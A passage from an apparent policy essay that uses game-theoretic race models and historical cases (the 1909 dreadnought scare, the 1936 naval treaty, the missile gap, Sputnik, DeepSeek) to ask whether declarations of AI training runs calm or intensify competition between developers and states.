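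Luck plays no part in that model, because the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to a race between two states. They use the term decisiveness for how strongly a small lead in performance (capability minus safety effort) raises the chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead))

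With a lead of 0.1, a state has a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20. Decisiveness tends to be low when nobody yet knows how to build the technology. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so a government could hardly tell how much an extra laboratory would help. By 1942 American officials could forecast fairly accurately how much longer the bomb would take.

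Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44. Below a decisiveness of about 6, the risk of disaster was lower when both states knew each other's capabilities. Above that, it was lower when each state knew only its own.

Two states that know they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners in a decisive race, but that reason weakens quickly as luck becomes more important. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability changes its behaviour more slowly in response. In a race that depends largely on luck, most of the danger therefore comes from weak states that gamble because they don't know how far behind they are.

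The turning point of 6 applies only to those settings. Above it, the extra risk from public knowledge doesn't keep growing. With the same enmity and range of capabilities, the formulas for a fully decisive race give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is public or private, as in the middle row of the table. So public knowledge adds the most risk, compared with private knowledge, somewhere between the turning point and a fully decisive race.

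In another version of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing its system carelessly. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the full burden of its own safety work but controls less of the total risk. This version seems closer to AI, where several developers test and sell powerful models and keep going when one pulls ahead.

### Where a declaration differs from the models

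Both models fix the teams' capabilities at the start, so a team that is behind can respond only by cutting safety. A real competitor could also rent more chips. If the company that owns 30,000 chips read the invented form, it might look for another 70,000 without changing its safety work. The race would then speed up without becoming more careless, and neither model would show any change.

A large gap may also calm a race less than the models predict. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which the race develops over time. In that model, a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high.

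In the models, the information is also true and describes capability, whereas a declaration mostly lists inputs such as compute. Suppose two developers each declare 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but one trains three times as efficiently. Both might conclude that they are level and shorten their safety tests, although the leader is far enough ahead to be careful. If the more efficient company had declared a third as much compute, its rival might have wrongly thought itself ahead and relaxed.

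The model also treats enmity as fixed, but openness could change it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and note that secrecy can hinder this. Teams that trust each other might agree not to cut corners at all, though rivals may be unable to reach such an agreement if checking it exposes too much. A declaration that reveals a near-tie looks harmful in the model, but it could still be worthwhile as part of such an agreement.

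### When an organiser wants more effort

Economists have studied a similar choice in prize contests, where an organiser decides when to tell competitors about each other's progress. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, consider two competitors and two stages. The first stage may be impossible, and the competitors find out only by trying. News that one competitor has finished it encourages the other by showing that the goal is achievable, but also discourages the other by showing that it is behind.

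A lack of progress is informative too. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that a new training method can work. It also thinks that, if the method can work, it and its rival each have a 50% chance of getting it to work within a year. After failing for a year, the developer lowers its estimate from 60% to 43%. If it also knows that its rival has failed, the estimate falls to 27%, and the developer is more likely to give up.

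In the contest model, silence therefore raises the chance that somebody eventually succeeds. With suitable prizes, openness makes a successful contest finish sooner. The organiser can also stay silent for a fixed time, then announce any progress. In the model, this always works better than full openness, and it works better than full silence when the first stage looks doubtful and the second takes a long time.

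Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare, in *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Pairs of players worked on puzzles that involved fitting valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, and in some games the first puzzle had no solution. Players who learned that they were behind tended to quit, and the experimenters found no sign that a rival's progress encouraged anyone. Under high uncertainty, players were more likely to solve the first puzzle with immediate news than with none, contrary to the theory, but the silent period worked best, as the theory predicted.

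The organiser in this research wants as much effort as possible, whereas a government trying to calm a race wants less. So the government shouldn't copy the recommended design, but it can learn from how people react. Declarations would expose failed runs, which might discourage everyone from pursuing the same method, while a declared success could encourage them to pursue it. Participants in the laboratory could also quit and collect another payment, but a government that thinks its security depends on AI has no comparable option.

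Even for an organiser, the best disclosure policy depends on the contest. In *Information disclosure in dynamic research contests*, Chen found that publishing every submission is the best of a natural set of policies when a contest has no fixed end.

### The dreadnought scare of 1909

Before the First World War, Germany published a timetable for building its navy, which let Britain plan its own shipbuilding. Both countries counted dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship that had made older ones obsolete. In late 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, learned that Germany had secretly promised contracts months ahead of the timetable.

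Seligmann uses the intelligence files in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* to show that this information was correct. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two ships to shipyards the previous autumn, and said he had done it to get a better price.

The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships ordered early would be finished early. It had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 and now feared 17, or even 21, against 18 British ones. Germany actually had 10. British officers had visited the impressive German shipyards and gun factories, but the intelligence files contain little sign that Britain knew about the slow deliveries of armour or the German navy's cumbersome purchasing rules. A large German warship still took 36 to 40 months to build. Britain therefore badly overestimated Germany's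 output despite knowing about an input, the orders.

Germany made what amounted to a declaration during the naval scare of 1909. On 29 March, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, told Parliament that Germany had said "verbally, but quite definitely" that it did not intend to speed up its shipbuilding programme or to have 13 dreadnoughts before the end of 1912. He said Germany had not given a binding undertaking (Hansard, 1909).

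Grey believed this and said it ruled out Germany having 13 ships by December 1910. But Germany could change its mind, and it could meanwhile stockpile gun mountings, the slowest part of a battleship to make. The statement also did not cover new types of ship or the years 1913 and 1914. The British government planned to build four dreadnoughts and wanted the power to order four more. In July it decided to build all eight.

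An honest declaration therefore corrected the most extreme estimate without stopping the orders. It came after Parliament had begun debating the navy's budget, and from a government that had just departed from its own timetable. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, said Britain needed "a large margin against lying". Someone who receives the invented form might reason as Grey did, because the form gives the size of one run but doesn't limit how many chips the company can collect for the next.

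Grey wanted the two navies to exchange building data directly, through the officers posted to each other's embassies. He thought messages relayed through ambassadors and foreign ministries would never remove the suspicion. *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) reports that the new British naval attaché in Berlin began suggesting in August 1910 that such an agreement was possible. By April 1911 the two countries had agreed to it in principle, according to *Germany and Britain* (Evening Post, 1911). A year later Winston Churchill, who by then ran the Admiralty, told Parliament that they were still negotiating (Hansard, 1912). They don't appear to have reached an agreement before the war, so nobody found out whether regular exchanges would have calmed the race.

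### Four months' notice

In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States agreed to exchange their naval building plans in the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936). Early each year, every member had to send the others its building programme, with the number of ships of each type and their largest guns. At least four months before starting a ship, it had to supply 15 details, including size, speed, fuel and armament. If it changed the design significantly before starting, it had to wait another four months. The recipients had to keep everything confidential until the builder published it.

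If an AI treaty copied that rule, a company that filed the invented form on 1 February 2027 couldn't start training until 1 June. That four-month wait would be longer than the training run, whereas it was a small part of the years it took to build a battleship.

The treaty's members feared Japan more than they feared each other. Japan had walked out of the negotiations in January, and in 1937 it secretly began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was about 64,000 tons when the treaty's limit was 35,000. In early 1938 the three members asked Japan whether it was building above the limit. Japan refused to answer, so they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

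The three governments inferred from Japan's silence that it was exceeding the limit, but they underestimated by how much. Its new ship, *Yamato*, was almost twice as large as they allowed. Uncertainty did speed up the race, as those who favour more openness would expect, but accurate information about the ship might have speeded it up more.

Germany agreed to exchange naval data with Britain in 1937 and reported the battleship *Bismarck* as 35,000 tons, when its true size was over 41,000. A false declaration can keep a rival calm for a while. The 1936 system of exchanging naval data therefore worked mainly between friendly countries, and we can learn little from it about whether honest declarations calm enemies.

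### Missiles and Sputnik

In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles able to reach America as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. By 1961 American officials had learned that the United States was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, according to figures that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. They suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its true position.

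But their own figures leave room for doubt. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built over 95% of them after it learned the truth. The false estimate may have started programmes that became hard to stop, since the Air Force and its suppliers had plans and budgets, but it can't have been the only reason for building so many.

Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into it, later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the American project continued even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

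The Soviet Union also did not relax once both sides knew that it was far behind. In October 1961 an American defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described the American lead. A year later Khrushchev placed missiles in Cuba, and many historians think Soviet weakness in long-range missiles was one reason. This is closer to Stafford's result that a large gap is dangerous between bitter enemies than to the simpler models.

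Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik, the first satellite, as their main historical example of a race between rivals who learn that they are close. The United States knew about the Soviet satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had not treated the American programme as urgent. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, Americans feared that the same rocket could carry a nuclear warhead. Eisenhower made the American programme a higher priority, but its first launch attempt failed in December. The army then launched a satellite on a different rocket in January 1958. By the mid-1960s, NASA was receiving more than 4% of the federal budget.

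The Soviet Union announced its plans for a satellite two years before launching Sputnik. In 1957 a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs published the frequencies the satellite would use. Few Americans took much notice until they could hear the signal, so the launch, rather than the earlier announcements, sped up the race.

These cases test the models only indirectly. They show how many ships, missiles and rockets governments built, but not whether competition made the work less safe, which is what the models predict. A country can cut precautions with or without a measurable increase in spending, and even a large increase doesn't necessarily mean it cut them.

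### DeepSeek's cost figure

In late December 2024, DeepSeek disclosed that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Its technical report also listed 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Readers could use these figures in the formula 6ND to calculate 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of the invented run.

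Stock markets hardly reacted. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and its app soon became one of the most downloaded in the United States. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping almost $600 billion off the company's value. As with Sputnik, people took the earlier disclosure seriously only after they had seen the result. The low cost figure then seemed alarming because it suggested that a Chinese company could come close to the American leaders with far fewer chips. Many readers also mistook the cost of one run for the cost of developing the model.

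On the day of the share fall, Sam Altman praised R1, welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but Altman had already said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that it would arrive in about two weeks. His promise to pull up releases shows that OpenAI wanted to appear faster, but o3-mini's release date doesn't show that DeepSeek sped OpenAI up.

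Spending didn't fall, though investors had feared it would. Meta had announced a budget of $60–65 billion for 2025 three days before the crash, and in April it raised this to $64–72 billion. The company attributed the increase to more AI data centres and more expensive hardware. DeepSeek may have strengthened Meta's resolve, but the company's plans were already large and growing.

It is also unclear what drove the political response. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Dario Amodei argued in an essay that DeepSeek's training cost was roughly in line with the usual decline, and that the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports. In April the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, before allowing them again in the summer. The timing fits a reaction to DeepSeek, but Washington had been tightening these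 controls since 2022, and its official reason was that the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers.

### Responses between American companies

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it scored well on tests. In early December Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, according to press reports of a staff memo. He told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, one of its senior executives, said the code red had helped but wasn't why the model came out that week. The episode is good evidence that a close rival's results can change what a company works on, but weaker evidence that they affect its release dates.

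Neither episode shows that a company reduced its safety testing. But in April 2025, OpenAI said in its revised safety framework that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause is close to the mechanism in the models, except that it would be triggered by a rival's weak safeguards rather than its capability. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause.

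Disclosure has also led to more disclosure. When OpenAI published its loss curve in November 2026, Anthropic replied 12 days later with its own. Neither company said the other's figures had changed its training plans. Anthropic announced its six-week delay during those 12 days, but gave other reasons for it. Two weeks is also too short to see a change in a project that takes months.

### How far apart are today's rivals?

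In the models, the size of a gap is relative to what a rival could gain by dropping all precautions. A lead in time can be converted in the same way. Claude Fable 5.2 scores three points more than GPT-6.2 Astra on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. At the trend of 29 points a year that dprkay calculated, this is a lead of about 5.4 weeks. The gap between the United States and China is wider. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

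Nobody has measured how much time a developer would save by abandoning all its safety work. For three guesses, this is the safety that the leader would choose in a fully decisive race with an enmity of 0.9:

| Time saved by dropping all precautions | Two companies 5.4 weeks apart | Two countries seven months apart |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.46 | 1 |
| 6 months | 0.23 | 1 |
| 12 months | 0.11 | 0.65 |

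The companies fall in the dangerous part of the model on all three guesses, and the countries mostly don't. The company figures are particularly rough because differences in test settings and unreleased models could change the order. The table also leaves out Google and the other developers, which could be close behind.

If the model is right, the United States should have room to be more cautious than it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump insisting in September 2026 that America was leading China "and all others". He still described AI as a contest to win, and his administration has promised to remove regulations it considers unnecessary obstacles. Believing that it is ahead has evidently not been enough to make the administration more cautious.

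One possible reason is that a lead in AI may not feel secure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its capability are imprecise, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. An advance that let AI improve itself quickly could also change who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American policy may be responding to a race that China isn't running, much as the Air Force did in the 1950s. Chinese declarations of modest training runs might then help, if Americans believed them and didn't suspect that China was getting strong results from little compute, as DeepSeek did.

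Between companies, the effect of knowing a rival's position depends a lot on how decisive the race is. So far it doesn't look very decisive, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another and all still have customers. Under those conditions, the models suggest that companies could learn each other's positions without much added danger. If automated research let a company turn a five-week lead into a permanent one, the race would become much more decisive, and a declaration that revealed a near-tie could give companies a reason to skip the last safety tests.
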